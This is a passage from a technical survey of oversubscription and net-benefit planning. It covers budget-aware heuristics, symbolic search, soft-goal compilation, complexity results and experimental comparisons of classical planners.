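A heuristic that ignores the budget is often useless for these problems. *A∗ Search and Bound-Sensitive Heuristics for Oversubscription Planning* (Katz and Keyder, 2022) illustrates this with an agent at the start of a line of three locations. Visiting each of the other two is worth 10, and each move costs 1. Without a budget the agent can visit both, so a heuristic that ignores the budget estimates that the agent will miss nothing. But with a budget of 1 the agent must miss 10, and with a budget of 0 it must miss 20. In many planning domains, an agent with unlimited resources can reach almost anything, so the heuristic's estimate is nearly always zero.

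Katz and Keyder adapted two heuristics to include the budget. The first is a version of $h^{max}$ that leaves out any action the agent provably cannot reach with its remaining budget. The second is a version of merge-and-shrink, which combines states to produce a much smaller graph. Before the search starts, it calculates a short list of missed values for each node of this graph, according to the budget left. In the example, the list for the starting location would show a missed value of 20 with a budget of 0, 10 with a budget of 1, and 0 with a budget of 2 or more. During the search, the planner only has to look up the entry for its remaining budget. Calculating exact values can take too long even in the smaller graph, so Katz and Keyder allow the method to underestimate the missed value but never to overestimate it.

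The two-cost version also lets planners use A\*, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. One route to a state may miss less value while another uses less of the budget, so Katz and Keyder's planner discards a route only if another route to the same state is at least as good on both.

They reran the tests on the benchmark problems, with these numbers solved at each budget level:

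| Search | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-bound, blind | 1,190 | 897 | 748 | 651 |
| A\*, blind | 1,182 | 892 | 743 | 658 |
| A\*, merge-and-shrink without the budget | 1,170 | 884 | 743 | 659 |
| A\*, merge-and-shrink with the budget | 1,178 | 898 | 778 | 701 |

Switching to A\* made little difference by itself. Including the budget in the heuristic helped most when the budget was large. When the budget is small, a planner can often examine every state it can reach, so the time it spends on estimates is largely wasted.

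### Searching whole sets of states

If planners have to examine most of the states reachable within the budget, they can save time by handling many at once. Speck and Katz do this with symbolic search, which represents a set of states by a compact test for membership. For example, the test "vase intact and door open" covers every state with those two facts, which is 1,048,576 states if 20 other binary fluents are free to vary. The planner stores these tests as decision diagrams, which are graphs that check one fact at a time, and it can calculate the successors of a whole set in one operation.

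The search starts from the initial state and proceeds in order of cost. For the robot, it would reach plan A's final state at cost 4 and plan B's at cost 9, and stop after using up the budget of 10. It can stop earlier if it finds a state with the highest possible value. Because it reaches lower-cost states first, it also finds the lowest-cost plan among the most valuable ones, although the problem definition does not require this.

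Across all four budget levels, Speck and Katz's symbolic search planner solved 3,929 of 6,668 problems, while the best version of A\* in their tests solved 3,524. The gap was proportionally wider at the full budget, where symbolic search solved 802 problems and the best A\* version solved 676. The later version of merge-and-shrink in Katz and Keyder's table solved 3,555 across the four levels, also well below the symbolic planner's total, though the two teams ran separate experiments.

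Symbolic planners for classical problems often search forwards from the initial state and backwards from the goal at the same time. Speck explains that this is difficult under a budget because there may be no fixed goal to start from. The planner would have to search backwards from the states of each possible value and could cover the entire state space several times.

### Choosing the goals first

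For large problems, finding a good plan quickly may be more useful than a guarantee of the best one. In *Selecting goals in oversubscription planning using relaxed plans*, García-Olaya, de la Rosa and Borrajo (2021) separate the choice of goals from the planning. Their program searches for a valuable subset of the goals that seems achievable within the budget. It then makes those goals hard and passes the problem to any ordinary planner. On several competition domains, this method did better than the leading oversubscription planners of the time.

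The program estimates which soft goals fit the budget by using relaxed plans, which assume that actions never make anything false. These plans are quick to calculate but often underestimate the cost. In a relaxed plan, the robot can drive straight through the vase and leave it intact, and it can open the door while the door stays closed. The estimated cost of delivering the cup and achieving both soft goals is therefore 4. With a budget of 10, the program would select both soft goals, but the real plan for them costs 11.

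García Olaya, Riddle and Barley (2025), in *Strategies to Improve Goal Selection in Satisficing Oversubscription Planning*, tried to correct this by estimating costs from real plans. Calculating all the estimates in advance can also take so long that no useful selection takes place, so they calculated each estimate only when the program needed it. Estimates from real plans led to more valuable first plans in their experiments, but the advantage shrank when the planner had more time to improve its result, because it could then revise a poor initial choice of goals.

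### Cutting an existing plan

Sometimes the budget falls after people have already approved a plan. Spacecraft operators, for instance, may prefer skipping some tasks in a checked sequence of commands to sending a new, unverified one. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* looks for the most valuable plan that can be made by deleting actions from the original and keeping the rest in order. If the robot's owner had approved plan C and then reduced the budget to 10, deleting the final action, which shuts the door, would give plan B.

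One method in the paper is the compilation mentioned earlier, which lets an oversubscription planner apply or skip each action in turn. The other writes the problem as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities whose variables here are all 0 or 1. Each action has a variable $y_i$ that equals 1 if the action stays in the plan, and the budget is a single inequality:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a_i)\, y_i \le b.$$

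Speck and Katz's symbolic planner solved 169 of 266 problems when the budget was 25 percent of the original plan's cost, 156 at 50 percent and 154 at 75 percent. The integer program solved 246 at every level. A larger budget gives the symbolic planner more combinations of actions to explore, but it changes only one number in the integer program.

The July 2026 extended version of *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* improved the integer program so that it solved all 266 problems, including some with plans of more than 3,000 actions. The original program had a variable for every fact at every step. The new one has variables for each fact only at the initial state and at steps where an action could change that fact, which removed 86 to 99.5 percent of the variables.

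These results depend on having a plan to start from, and the best plan within the new budget may not be a shortened version of the old one. If the owner cut the robot's budget to 8, no plan made by deleting steps from plan C would fit the budget and still make a delivery. Plan A, which takes a different route across the hall, would still deliver the cup for 4.

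## What the reduction does to computational difficulty

Speck writes that soft-goal values in net-benefit planning have "no expressive power", because Keyder and Geffner's compilation removes them. This claim concerns how concisely a language can state problems and plans. It leaves open whether soft goals make problems harder to solve, and whether a planner's guarantee for the compiled problem is useful for the original.

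### What "no expressive power" means

Nebel's definition of a fair compilation, called a compilation scheme, limits the size of the compiled problem but not the compiler's running time. It allows any running time because a proof that a language cannot express some feature concisely must rule out even very slow compilers.

Nebel grades these schemes by how much they lengthen plans. For an original plan of $n$ steps, the limits are:

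| Grade | Longest compiled plan allowed |
|---|---|
| exact | $n + k$ |
| linear | $c \cdot n + k$ |
| polynomial | any fixed polynomial in $n$ and the size of the problem |

The constants $c$ and $k$ must be the same for all problems. Keyder and Geffner's construction turns a plan of $n$ steps into one of $n + m + 1$ steps, where $m$ is the number of soft goals. If no problem has more than ten soft goals, $k = 11$ is enough and the construction belongs in the exact grade. Without such a limit, no constants work, because an empty plan becomes a plan of $m + 1$ steps, which is 1,001 steps for a problem with 1,000 soft goals. Strictly speaking, the construction therefore belongs in the polynomial grade.

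Nebel's test is also too easy for soft goals because it checks only whether a plan exists. Soft goals never affect that, so a compiler that deleted them would pass. Keyder and Geffner's compilation meets a stricter standard, since it preserves the optimal plans, the ranking of all plans and the differences in net benefit between them.

The compiled problem also stays in the same worst-case class, since net-benefit planning and lowest-cost planning are both PSPACE-complete. This means they are among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though it may need exponential time. Planning belongs to PSPACE because a program can work through a plan one action at a time, remembering only the current state and the cost so far.

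We learn little from this agreement, because the class is so broad. Planning is PSPACE-complete in every language of Nebel's family, from plain STRIPS to one with conditional effects, arbitrary formulas and incomplete descriptions of states. *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) proves that a planning language stays in the class even if working out the effect of a single action is a PSPACE-complete problem. Oversubscription planning is PSPACE-complete too, although researchers have found no simple way to reduce it to ordinary planning. Finer measures do separate problems with soft goals from problems without them.

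### Nearly optimal plans

A percentage guarantee on compiled cost can allow a large loss of net benefit, as plan B showed. The size of such losses follows from the total value of the soft goals, $U$, and the best possible net benefit, $u^*$. If a planner guarantees a compiled cost of at most $(1 + \varepsilon)$ times the minimum, its plan $\pi$ satisfies

$$U - u(\pi) \le (1 + \varepsilon)(U - u^*), \quad\text{so}\quad u(\pi) \ge u^* - \varepsilon\,(U - u^*).$$

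For the robot, $U$ is 13 and $u^*$ is 2, so a 10 percent guarantee ensures a net benefit of only 0.9. If the best net benefit were 10 out of 13, the same guarantee would ensure 9.7. A percentage guarantee is therefore useful when the best plan earns most of the total value at a low cost, but nearly worthless when most of that value is out of reach or expensive.

Network design has a similar pair of problems. In a prize-collecting Steiner tree problem, a company chooses which customers to connect to a network, where each connection has a cost and each customer a value. *An Algorithmic Framework for the Exact Solution of the Prize-Collecting Steiner Tree* describes two ways to score a network. The company can maximize net worth, the value of the connected customers minus the cost of the connections, or it can minimize the cost of the connections plus the value of the customers left out. As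 with soft goals, the two scores add up to a constant, so the same network is best on both.

*Prize-Collecting Steiner Tree* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the penalty form whose result is at most 1.79 times the minimum. This does not guarantee a good net worth. If there is one customer, worth 10, and a connection costs 9, connecting the customer scores 9 in the penalty form and doing nothing scores 10, which is well within the guarantee. But doing nothing has a net worth of 0, while the best net worth is 1. For a version of the problem in which the points of the network have costs as well as prizes, no approximation algorithm can guarantee any finite ratio for net worth.

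Net-benefit planning has the same difficulty. A construction from Aghighi and Bäckström (2016), in *A Multi-Parameter Complexity Analysis of Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, makes this easy to see, though they designed it for another purpose. Take an ordinary planning problem and ask whether it has a plan of at most $\ell$ actions. Give every action a cost of 1. Then add a final action, also costing 1, that requires all the original goals and achieves a new fluent. This fluent is the only soft goal, and its value is $\ell + 2$. A plan that reaches the original goals in $j$ actions and then applies the final action has a net benefit of

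$$(\ell + 2) - (j + 1) = \ell + 1 - j,$$

which is positive exactly when $j$ is at most $\ell$. A plan that never applies the final action earns nothing. An algorithm that guaranteed any fixed fraction of the best net benefit, even a millionth, would have to return a plan with a positive net benefit whenever one existed. It would therefore answer the original question about plan length, which is NP-hard. No efficient algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

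The compilation obscures this difficulty because the compiled costs differ by only a small percentage. If $\ell$ is 99 and the shortest plan has 99 actions, that plan's compiled cost is 100. The compiled cost of doing nothing is 101, only 1 percent higher.

A guarantee can also be lost in the opposite direction. Tan and Grastien (2026), in *Inapproximability of STRIPS Planning*, study the problem of achieving as many goals as possible, which is net-benefit planning with zero-cost actions and goals worth 1 each. They translate logical formulas into planning problems. Each formula is a list of three-part clauses, such as "x or y or not z", and a clause is satisfied if at least one part is true. In the planning problem, some actions permanently set each variable to true or false, and others achieve a clause's goal once one of its parts is true.

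An efficient algorithm can always find values that satisfy at least seven-eighths of the clauses, so the original form of these problems has a guarantee of 7/8. Tan and Grastien prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction of the achievable goals unless P = NP, even when every action has only one precondition and one effect. In the compiled form, the cost is the number of missed goals. If some choice of values satisfies every clause, the lowest cost is 0, and an algorithm with any finite approximation ratio would have to find a plan with a cost of exactly 0. That would solve an NP-hard problem, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a finite ratio for the compiled form unless P = NP.

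Under the compilation, therefore, only guarantees stated as a fixed difference, not as a percentage, carry over from one form to the other.

### When one number stays small

A problem that is hard in general may be manageable when some number in it is small. Parameterised complexity theory studies this by measuring running time against both the input size, $n$, and a chosen number, $k$, called the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $f$ is any computable function and $c$ is a constant. The running time may rise steeply with $k$, but for any fixed $k$ it is polynomial in $n$, and the exponent $c$ is the same for every $k$.

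Harder problems fall into a series of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on up to W[P]. Researchers expect W[2]-complete problems not to be fixed-parameter tractable, but an algorithm can still solve them in polynomial time for each fixed $k$, with an exponent of $n$ that grows with $k$. Para-NP-hard problems are harder still, and are typically NP-hard even when the parameter is a fixed number such as 1.

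*Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* (Aghighi and Bäckström, 2015) uses this theory to separate two problems that are both PSPACE-complete. For lowest-cost planning, the parameter is the cost limit. If every cost is a positive whole number, a plan that costs at most 5 has at most five actions. With 100 actions to choose from, there are about 10 billion sequences to check. Doubling the number of actions multiplies that by about 32, which is still polynomial growth. Aghighi and Bäckström prove that this problem is W[2]-complete, as is finding a shortest plan.

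For net-benefit planning, the parameter is the net benefit that the plan must reach. It does not limit the plan's length, since a plan can achieve goals worth 1,000,001 at a cost of 1,000,000 and have a net benefit of 1. In the construction with the extra final action, the required net benefit is 1 for every value of $\ell$. The problem is therefore NP-hard with the parameter fixed at 1, which makes net-benefit planning para-NP-hard even when all costs and values are positive whole numbers.

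Keyder and Geffner's compilation turns one of these problems into the other, which is consistent with the result. A reduction preserves parameterised difficulty only if the new parameter depends on nothing but the old one. The compilation turns a required net benefit of $b$ into a cost limit of $U - b$, where $U$ is the total value. If $b$ stays at 1 while $U$ grows from 100 to 1,000,000, the cost limit grows from 99 to 999,999. Aghighi and Bäckström point out that neither this compilation nor Aghighi and Jonsson's preserves the parameter.

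The free $end$ and $collect$ actions are another complication, because lowest-cost planning is itself para-NP-hard when zero costs are allowed. If every action is free and the cost limit is 0, the task is just to decide whether any plan exists.

In the 2016 paper, Aghighi and Bäckström repair the reduction by making the total value a second parameter. They also change the accounting actions. Ending the ordinary part of the plan costs 1, and there are no collect actions. For each soft goal the plan missed, the planner can apply an action that makes the goal true at a cost equal to the goal's value. A net benefit of at least $b$ then corresponds to a compiled cost of at most $U - b + 1$. If the robot must reach a net benefit of 2, the limit is 12. Plan C meets this limit at 11 + 1 = 12, but plan B exceeds it at 9 + 1 + 3 = 13.

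The results for positive whole-number values, and for whole-number costs that are positive unless stated otherwise, are as follows.

| Problem | Parameter | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-cost planning | cost limit | W[2]-complete |
| Lowest-cost planning with free actions allowed | cost limit | para-NP-hard |
| Net-benefit planning | required net benefit | para-NP-hard |
| Net-benefit planning | required net benefit and total value | W[2]-complete |

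The free actions matter less than the total value $U$, which the compilation cannot keep small and which also spoils percentage guarantees. Aghighi and Bäckström also prove that lowest-cost planning with free actions returns to W[2] if the number of free actions in a plan is a second parameter. Keyder and Geffner's compiled plans have at most $m + 1$ new free steps, and $m$ is no larger than $U$ if each soft goal is worth at least 1.

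Fractional costs cause a related problem. Multiplying all the costs by a common denominator gives whole numbers and leaves the best plan unchanged, but the cost limit grows by the same factor. With costs in halves and thirds, the factor is 6, so a limit of 5 becomes 30. Large denominators can make the factor very large. Aghighi and Bäckström find that lowest-cost planning with positive fractional costs is para-NP-hard, but is again in W[2] if the largest denominator is also a parameter.

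Arguably, these classifications should not carry much weight in planning. Bäckström and Jonsson showed in 2011 that, with plan length as the parameter, planning is fixed-parameter tractable whenever the number of actions is at most some increasing function of the length allowed. That function can grow arbitrarily fast, because the definition of fixed-parameter tractability places no practical limit on $f(k)$. By this measure, the hard cases are very short plans chosen from a huge number of actions, which is the reverse of most people's experience with planners. The result for net benefit is more robust, since it rests on ordinary NP-hardness with the parameter fixed at 1. But it concerns the worst case, and many real problems may be much easier.

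### Problems that soft goals make hard

Some planning problems are easy because their actions are simple. If actions have no preconditions, for example, a program can build a plan backwards in polynomial time. It picks a last action that undoes none of the goals, crosses off the goals this action achieves, and repeats this for the remaining goals.

The method no longer works when the planner may choose which goals to give up. In a building where each switch turns on one lamp and turns off all the lamps connected to it, it is easy to see that two connected lamps cannot both be on at the end. It is much harder to find the largest number that can be on together, because this requires finding the largest group of lamps with no connections between them. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard in general. Tan and Grastien use actions of this kind to prove that no efficient algorithm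 can guarantee more than 94/95 of the achievable goals unless P = NP, even if each action has at most four effects.

Aghighi and Jonsson identified where soft goals make planning harder by limiting the number and kind of preconditions and effects. When actions have no preconditions, ordinary planning is in P, the class of efficiently solvable problems, but planning with soft goals is NP-complete once actions may have two effects. Soft goals also take planning from P to NP-complete when each action has a single effect and its preconditions only require facts to be true. These hardness proofs need no action costs and give all goals the same value, so the difficulty comes from choosing among the goals.

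When actions have no preconditions and only one effect each, planning with soft goals remains easy. For each goal, the planner finds the lowest-cost action that achieves it and uses that action if the goal's value exceeds the action's cost.

Aghighi and Jonsson found such jumps in difficulty in only a few borderline cases. If ordinary planning is NP-complete for a class of problems, and the class allows any choice of goals, then achieving as many goals as possible is also NP-complete, because a short proof that a plan exists for some set of goals can include the list of goals. In every class where they could settle the exact difficulty, adding values and costs made no further difference. It can make a difference in other classes. They cite one in which all the goals are always achievable but finding the shortest plan is PSPACE-hard, so counting achievable goals is trivial while maximizing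 net benefit is PSPACE-complete.

None of this conflicts with Keyder and Geffner's theorem, because the compiled problem need not belong to the same restricted class as the original. Their construction adds the precondition *normal-mode* to every ordinary action, so a problem whose actions had no preconditions is no longer in the easy class once compiled. Aghighi and Jonsson likewise note that their counter-based compilation may break every restriction they study except the limit of two values per variable.

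### Easy problems that stay easy

A compiler can sometimes avoid this by fitting the accounting to the problem's structure. *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Katz and Mirkis, 2016) classifies problems by their causal graphs, which have an arrow from one variable to another if some action that changes the second also requires or changes the first. In a fork, one central variable influences all the others, which do not influence each other. A workshop with one power supply and many machines could have this structure. In an inverted fork, many variables influence a single one.

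Keyder and Geffner's mode fluents would add arrows to every other variable in the causal graph, so it would no longer be a fork. Katz and Mirkis instead give each variable that has a value attached one extra setting, "settled", and make that setting its goal. The vase could then be intact, broken or settled. Moving from intact to settled costs 0, and moving from broken to settled costs 10. Each new action involves only one variable, so the causal graph gains no arrows. If breaking the vase requires it to be intact, the robot cannot settle it and then break it.

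The reduction alone keeps net-benefit planning in P for inverted forks whose central variable has a bounded number of values. For forks with a two-valued central variable, the reduction adds a third value to that variable, and lowest-cost planning for forks with a three-valued central variable is NP-complete in general. But no action leads out of the added value, so Katz and Mirkis could adapt the existing algorithm.

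A fixed budget removes this advantage even from the simplest problems. Suppose a rover has several unrelated tasks, each with a cost and a value. To maximize net benefit, it performs every task that is worth more than it costs. With a budget, it has to find the most valuable set of tasks that fits, which is the knapsack problem. If the budget is 10, a task with cost 6 and value 7 looks better than either of two tasks that each have cost 5 and value 5, but those two together fit the budget and earn 10.

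| Structure | Net benefit | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| independent two-valued variables | in P | weakly NP-complete |
| fork, two-valued centre | in P | weakly NP-complete |
| inverted fork, bounded centre | in P | weakly NP-complete |
| fork, three-valued centre | NP-hard | strongly NP-complete |

"Weakly" means an algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in the numerical value of the budget, so a budget of 1,000 is manageable but one with 50 digits is not. Strongly NP-complete problems stay hard even when the numbers are small. Katz and Mirkis found one way to keep budgeted problems easy. If every final state is worth either zero or one fixed amount, and a short list of conditions describes the valuable states, a program can find the lowest-cost plan for each condition and check whether any of those plans fits the budget.

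Net benefit is not always the easier of the two models. *On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025) treats both as optimization problems with polynomially bounded cost budgets, rather than as yes-or-no questions about a threshold, and places both in the class OptP$[L^{O(1)}]$. OptP contains problems of finding the best value among solutions a program can check quickly, and the bracketed expression limits the number of binary digits in that value.

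If all goals have the same reward and all actions the same cost, oversubscription planning becomes complete for the lower class OptP$[O(\log L)]$, while net-benefit planning keeps its complexity. With equal rewards, the best value under a budget depends only on how many goals a plan can achieve within it. For 1,000 goals, that number has 1,001 possible values, so ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find it.

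## How planners perform on compiled problems

The theorem guarantees that a compiled problem has the same best plans as the original, but it doesn't establish how quickly a planner can find them. Keyder and Geffner reported in 2009 that ordinary planners did better on compiled problems than specialised planners did on the originals. Benton and colleagues had just found the opposite. The two teams used different planners, and much of the disagreement stems from how a planner estimates the cost of collecting or forgoing a soft goal.

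### The 2009 experiments

Three optimal planners competed in the net-benefit track of the 2008 planning competition, which had 180 problems, 30 in each of six domains. All three also had versions for ordinary planning with action costs. Keyder and Geffner ran those versions on the compiled problems, using the competition's machines and its limits of 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory. They also fixed the order of the collect and forgo actions.

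| Planner | Original problems solved | Compiled problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gamer | 71 | 47 (three domains only) |
| HSP\* | 49 | 71 and 78 (two versions) |
| MIPS-XXL | 55 | 50 |

The best ordinary planner solved 78 problems and the best specialised one solved 71. Ordinary planners also had the highest score in five of the six domains. In the sixth, openstacks, they solved six problems and Gamer's specialised version solved seven.

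The improvement in HSP\* cannot be attributed to the compilation alone. The specialised version found an optimal plan for roughly every subset of the soft goals, which the compilation makes unnecessary. But it also used IDA\*, which saves memory by restarting the search with increasing cost limits, while the ordinary versions used A\*. The experiment does not isolate the effect of either change. The other planners' results changed much less. Gamer rose from 42 to 47 in the three domains where both versions could run, and MIPS-XXL fell by five. Gamer's ordinary version could not run in the other three domains because their actions had numeric preconditions.

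HSP\* also had a bug that could produce invalid or suboptimal plans in the transport domain. Keyder and Geffner checked its plans there and found them all valid, and optimal wherever they could compare them with another planner's.

The second experiment used satisficing planners on 110 problems. LAMA, which had just won the 2008 competition's track for ordinary satisficing planners, ran on the compiled versions, while three specialised planners ran on the originals. The table shows the number of problems on which each planner's best plan after 30 minutes was at least as good as any other planner's.

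| Planner | Elevators (30 problems) | Openstacks (30) | Pegsol (30) | Rovers (20) | All 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, compiled | 23 | 28 | 29 | 17 | 97 |
| MIPS-XXL | 8 | 2 | 23 | 1 | 34 |
| SGPlan | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| YochanPS | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Keyder and Geffner give LAMA's total as 98 in their text, but their figures for the four domains add up to 97. Most of MIPS-XXL's successes were on 23 problems in pegsol, a version of peg solitaire, and LAMA found equally good plans for 22 of them.

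This is a large lead, but the comparison was limited. Keyder and Geffner left out the domains with numeric preconditions, because no leading cost-based planner could handle them. Rovers was the only 2006 domain they used, because their compiler could not handle the soft goals in the others. The counts show how often a planner was best, but not by how much. LAMA had also competed in a well-attended track, while the organisers had cancelled the matching track for specialised planners.

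### A specialised planner that did better

Benton and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using two planners that shared a search algorithm. YochanPS kept the soft goals and their values. YochanCOST turned them into hard goals with a variant of Keyder and Geffner's 2007 compilation. This variant had no end mode. As in YochanPS, ordinary actions deleted the accounting records, so the planner had to collect or forgo each soft goal again.

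In five domains from the 2006 competition's "simple preferences" track, YochanPS and YochanCOST solved the same number of problems except in the trucking domain, where YochanPS solved 14 and YochanCOST solved 12. Their plans differed more in quality. On the harder rover problems, YochanCOST returned the empty plan and did not improve on it in the time allowed. In a domain where a buyer collects goods from several markets, whenever YochanPS found a better plan than YochanCOST, that plan was also longer. Both planners found their first plans at about the same speed, but YochanCOST often stopped finding better ones while YochanPS continued to improve.

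Benton and colleagues concluded that handling soft goals directly guides the search better than compiling them into hard goals. The planner YochanPS estimates which soft goals are worth pursuing from each state it reaches and leaves the others out of its estimate, so it can return to a goal that didn't seem worth pursuing earlier.

Keyder and Geffner gave two other explanations. YochanCOST used an uninformative heuristic, which led it to plans that forgo every soft goal, and it did not fix the order of the accounting actions, so it had far more states to search. Results from the rover domain, which both teams used, support these explanations. LAMA found the best plan for 17 of the 20 compiled problems there, and YochanPS for only two of the originals, so the compilation itself was not what caused YochanCOST's poor results. But Keyder and Geffner did not test the other four domains, so only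 the rover results support their reply.

### How heuristics treat collect and forgo

These planners base their estimates on relaxed plans, in which actions never make anything false. For each soft goal, a relaxed plan must contain either a collect action, along with any actions needed to make the goal true, or a forgo action.

Suppose a rover can earn 20 by photographing a crater, which takes five actions that cost 1 each. A heuristic that counts actions compares six steps for collecting with one for forgoing, so its relaxed plan always forgoes the photograph and contains no driving. It therefore rates states near the crater no better than states far from it. Benton and colleagues observed that doing nothing is always easiest when measured by search depth. A heuristic that adds up costs compares 5 for collecting with 20 for forgoing, so its relaxed plan includes the drive.

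Adding up costs can still mislead a planner when soft goals share work. Suppose the drive to a crater costs 4 and the rover can take two photographs there, each costing 1 and worth 4. Each photograph on its own costs 5, more than it is worth, so a heuristic that picks the lowest-cost option for each goal separately will forgo both at a cost of 8, although taking both would cost only 6. The estimate becomes correct once the rover is at the crater, but it doesn't guide the planner to send the rover there.

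Soft goals that are already true cause the opposite error. The robot's relaxed plan drives through the vase, still collects for both soft goals and costs 4, while the best plan for the compiled problem costs 11. The estimate includes the penalty of 10 only after the robot has broken the vase, although the search can then go back to an earlier state.

Zero-cost actions are another difficulty. In many soft-goal problems only the forgo actions have a cost, so a search guided only by cost has no measure of progress while it applies ordinary actions. *G-Value Plateaus*, by Benton, Talamadupula and colleagues, describes this weakness of best-first search for objectives whose value stays the same from step to step. LAMA therefore adds 1 to the cost of every action when it calculates its estimates, so that they favor shorter routes.

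This remedy makes the heuristic sensitive to the scale of the values. If the photograph is worth 1 and the five actions leading to it are free, the rover should take it. But with the extra 1 per action, collecting appears to cost 6 and forgoing only 2. Multiplying every value and cost by 100 leaves the best plan unchanged, but forgoing then appears to cost 101, so the heuristic favours the photograph. Partly for this reason, Benton and colleagues multiplied their penalties by 100 and gave each ordinary action a cost of 1. The effect may also help explain why LAMA achieved none of the 17 soft goals in Ceriani and Gerevini's largest trucking problem, where actions were free and every preference was worth 1.

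The number of states also affects performance. YochanCOST can start its accounting after any action and do it in any order, so the number of states grows exponentially, which a fixed order prevents. Benton and colleagues noted that the forgo actions "can quickly clog the search space", since the planner has to consider each one at every step.

### Stronger specialised planners

Few research groups kept building planners for soft goals, the main exception being Amanda Coles and Andrew Coles. The 2011 International Planning Competition invited entries for two preference tracks but dropped both because too few planners entered, while its other four tracks had 55 entries in total.

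Coles and Coles (2011) designed the planner LPRPG-P so that its relaxed plans achieve the hard goals and every preference still within reach. A standard heuristic covers only the hard goals, so once a planner has achieved them, it has almost no guidance in searching for better plans. LPRPG-P also records which preferences a plan would have to violate to reach each fact, and favours the route with the lowest penalty.

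Coles and Coles compared LPRPG-P with other planners on the 90 "simple preferences" problems of four 2006 domains, but did not run any planner on compiled problems. They scored each plan by its cost relative to the best known, so a planner that matched the best known plan on every problem would score 90. LPRPG-P scored 60.5, and the same anytime search with a standard heuristic scored 50.2. SGPlan scored highest, at 80.2, but its code recognised competition domains by their text. When they changed the domain names and added an action that no plan could use, SGPlan's score fell to 21.7.

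They did so two years later. Coles and Coles (2013), in *Searching for Good Solutions in Goal-Dense Search Spaces*, started from the observation that when all goals are soft, every state is a goal state, and a planner needs to know which better states are close. Their planner makes one relaxed plan for all the reachable soft goals and marks each action with the goals it serves. By leaving out the actions for some goals, it obtains several estimates from the same relaxed plan. For example:

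| Soft goals included | Actions still needed | Value missed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 13 |
| the easier one | 5 | 5 |
| both | 9 | 0 |

The planner needs about five more actions to improve on the best plan found so far if that plan misses a value of 10, and about nine if it misses only 4. The planner alternates between states close to any improvement and states close to achieving everything.

On domains that LAMA could handle in compiled form, this planner found the better plan on 56 problems and the 2011 version of LAMA did on 21. They tied on 71 problems, most of them small or from the pegsol domain. Both planners had 30 minutes per problem.

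LAMA did better in elevators and rovers, where action costs largely determine a plan's quality, while the specialised planner did better where the main difficulty was choosing the right combination of soft goals. These counts depend heavily on which planners are compared. In openstacks, LAMA had the best plan for 28 of the 30 problems in Keyder and Geffner's experiment, but the newer LAMA had the best or equal best plan for three in a comparison of several planners by Coles and Coles.

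Coles and Coles also gave the compiled files to OPTIC, the planner they had started from, which uses much the same guidance as LPRPG-P. OPTIC found the best or equal best plan for 83 problems in their original form but only 51 in compiled form, 30 of them in pegsol. Compilation hurts a planner that is good at reasoning about preferences, because it hides them among the action costs. LAMA is much better at minimising action costs, so the compiled form suits it.

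### Abandoning plans that have lost too much

*Improving Plan Quality through Heuristics for Guiding and Pruning the Search* (Percassi, Gerevini and Geffner, 2017), co-written by one of the compilation's inventors, keeps LAMA's usual heuristics for choosing where to search next and adds another for choosing which partial plans to abandon. The added heuristic has to be admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost, because otherwise the planner might discard the best plan.

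Their simplest version adds up the forgo costs of all the soft goals that would be unreachable even if actions never made anything false. If the vase is broken and nothing can repair it, the sum includes its forgo cost of 10. An open door adds nothing, because the robot can still shut it. Suppose the planner has already found plan C, with a compiled cost of 11, and is considering a partial plan that has broken the vase at a cost of 4 so far. That is still below 11, but adding the unavoidable 10 brings it to 14, so the planner can abandon the partial plan at once.

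Percassi and colleagues tested this on 220 soft-goal problems with zero-cost actions, comparing LAMA with and without the pruning. Pruning led to a better plan on 72 problems and a worse one on eight. With pruning, the search expanded about an eighth as many states to reach plans of equal quality, and LAMA proved its plan optimal on 75 problems, compared with 58 without it. On 80 problems with both soft goals and action costs, pruning improved 28 plans and worsened none, but 27 of the improvements were in the openstacks domain.

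A more elaborate pruning heuristic, LM-cut, gave the same 72 and eight on the first set. On 460 problems without soft goals, it improved 41 plans and worsened 33. Pruning thus seems to help largely by detecting early that a soft goal can no longer be achieved.

With pruning, LAMA caught up with the specialised planners. The scores below again measure each plan against the best one found.

| Planner | Free actions (180 problems) | Action costs (80 problems) | Total |
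|---|---|---|---|
| Coles and Coles's 2013 planner | 164.7 | 75.2 | 239.9 |
| LAMA with pruning, compiled | 162.0 | 77.7 | 239.7 |
| OPTIC | 157.7 | 62.4 | 220.1 |

This comparison leaves out 40 openstacks problems with free actions, because the specialised planners did not support their conditional effects. Pruning had improved LAMA's plans on 31 of those 40. The overall tie is good evidence that compilation need not put a planner at a disadvantage if the planner can detect when it has lost a soft goal. LAMA tied only with a heuristic designed to account for the forgo actions, so the result doesn't show that any ordinary planner would do as well.

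### Symbolic search and planning against the clock

Symbolic planners, which search whole sets of states at once, depend less on heuristics and so avoid many of these mistakes. One of them, Gamer, won the 2008 net-benefit track. In *Optimal Symbolic Planning with Action Costs and Preferences*, Edelkamp and Kissmann describe a symbolic branch-and-bound search that minimises violation penalties plus action costs without compiling the soft goals away.

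Symbolic search without a heuristic is now among the strongest methods for optimal planning. Speck showed that even a perfect heuristic can make symbolic search exponentially slower. In *Symbolic Search for Cost-Optimal Planning with Expressive Model Extensions*, Speck, Seipp and Torralba (2025) note that symbolic search was a key component of planners that won awards in the optimal track of the planning competitions in 2014, 2018 and 2023. They extend it to conditional effects, derived facts and action costs that depend on the state. Compiling away any of these features can make a problem much larger.

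State-dependent costs would also let a single final action replace the chain of collect and forgo actions. The action's cost would be the total penalty for all missed soft goals. For the robot, it would be 13 after plan A, 3 after plan B and nothing after plan C.

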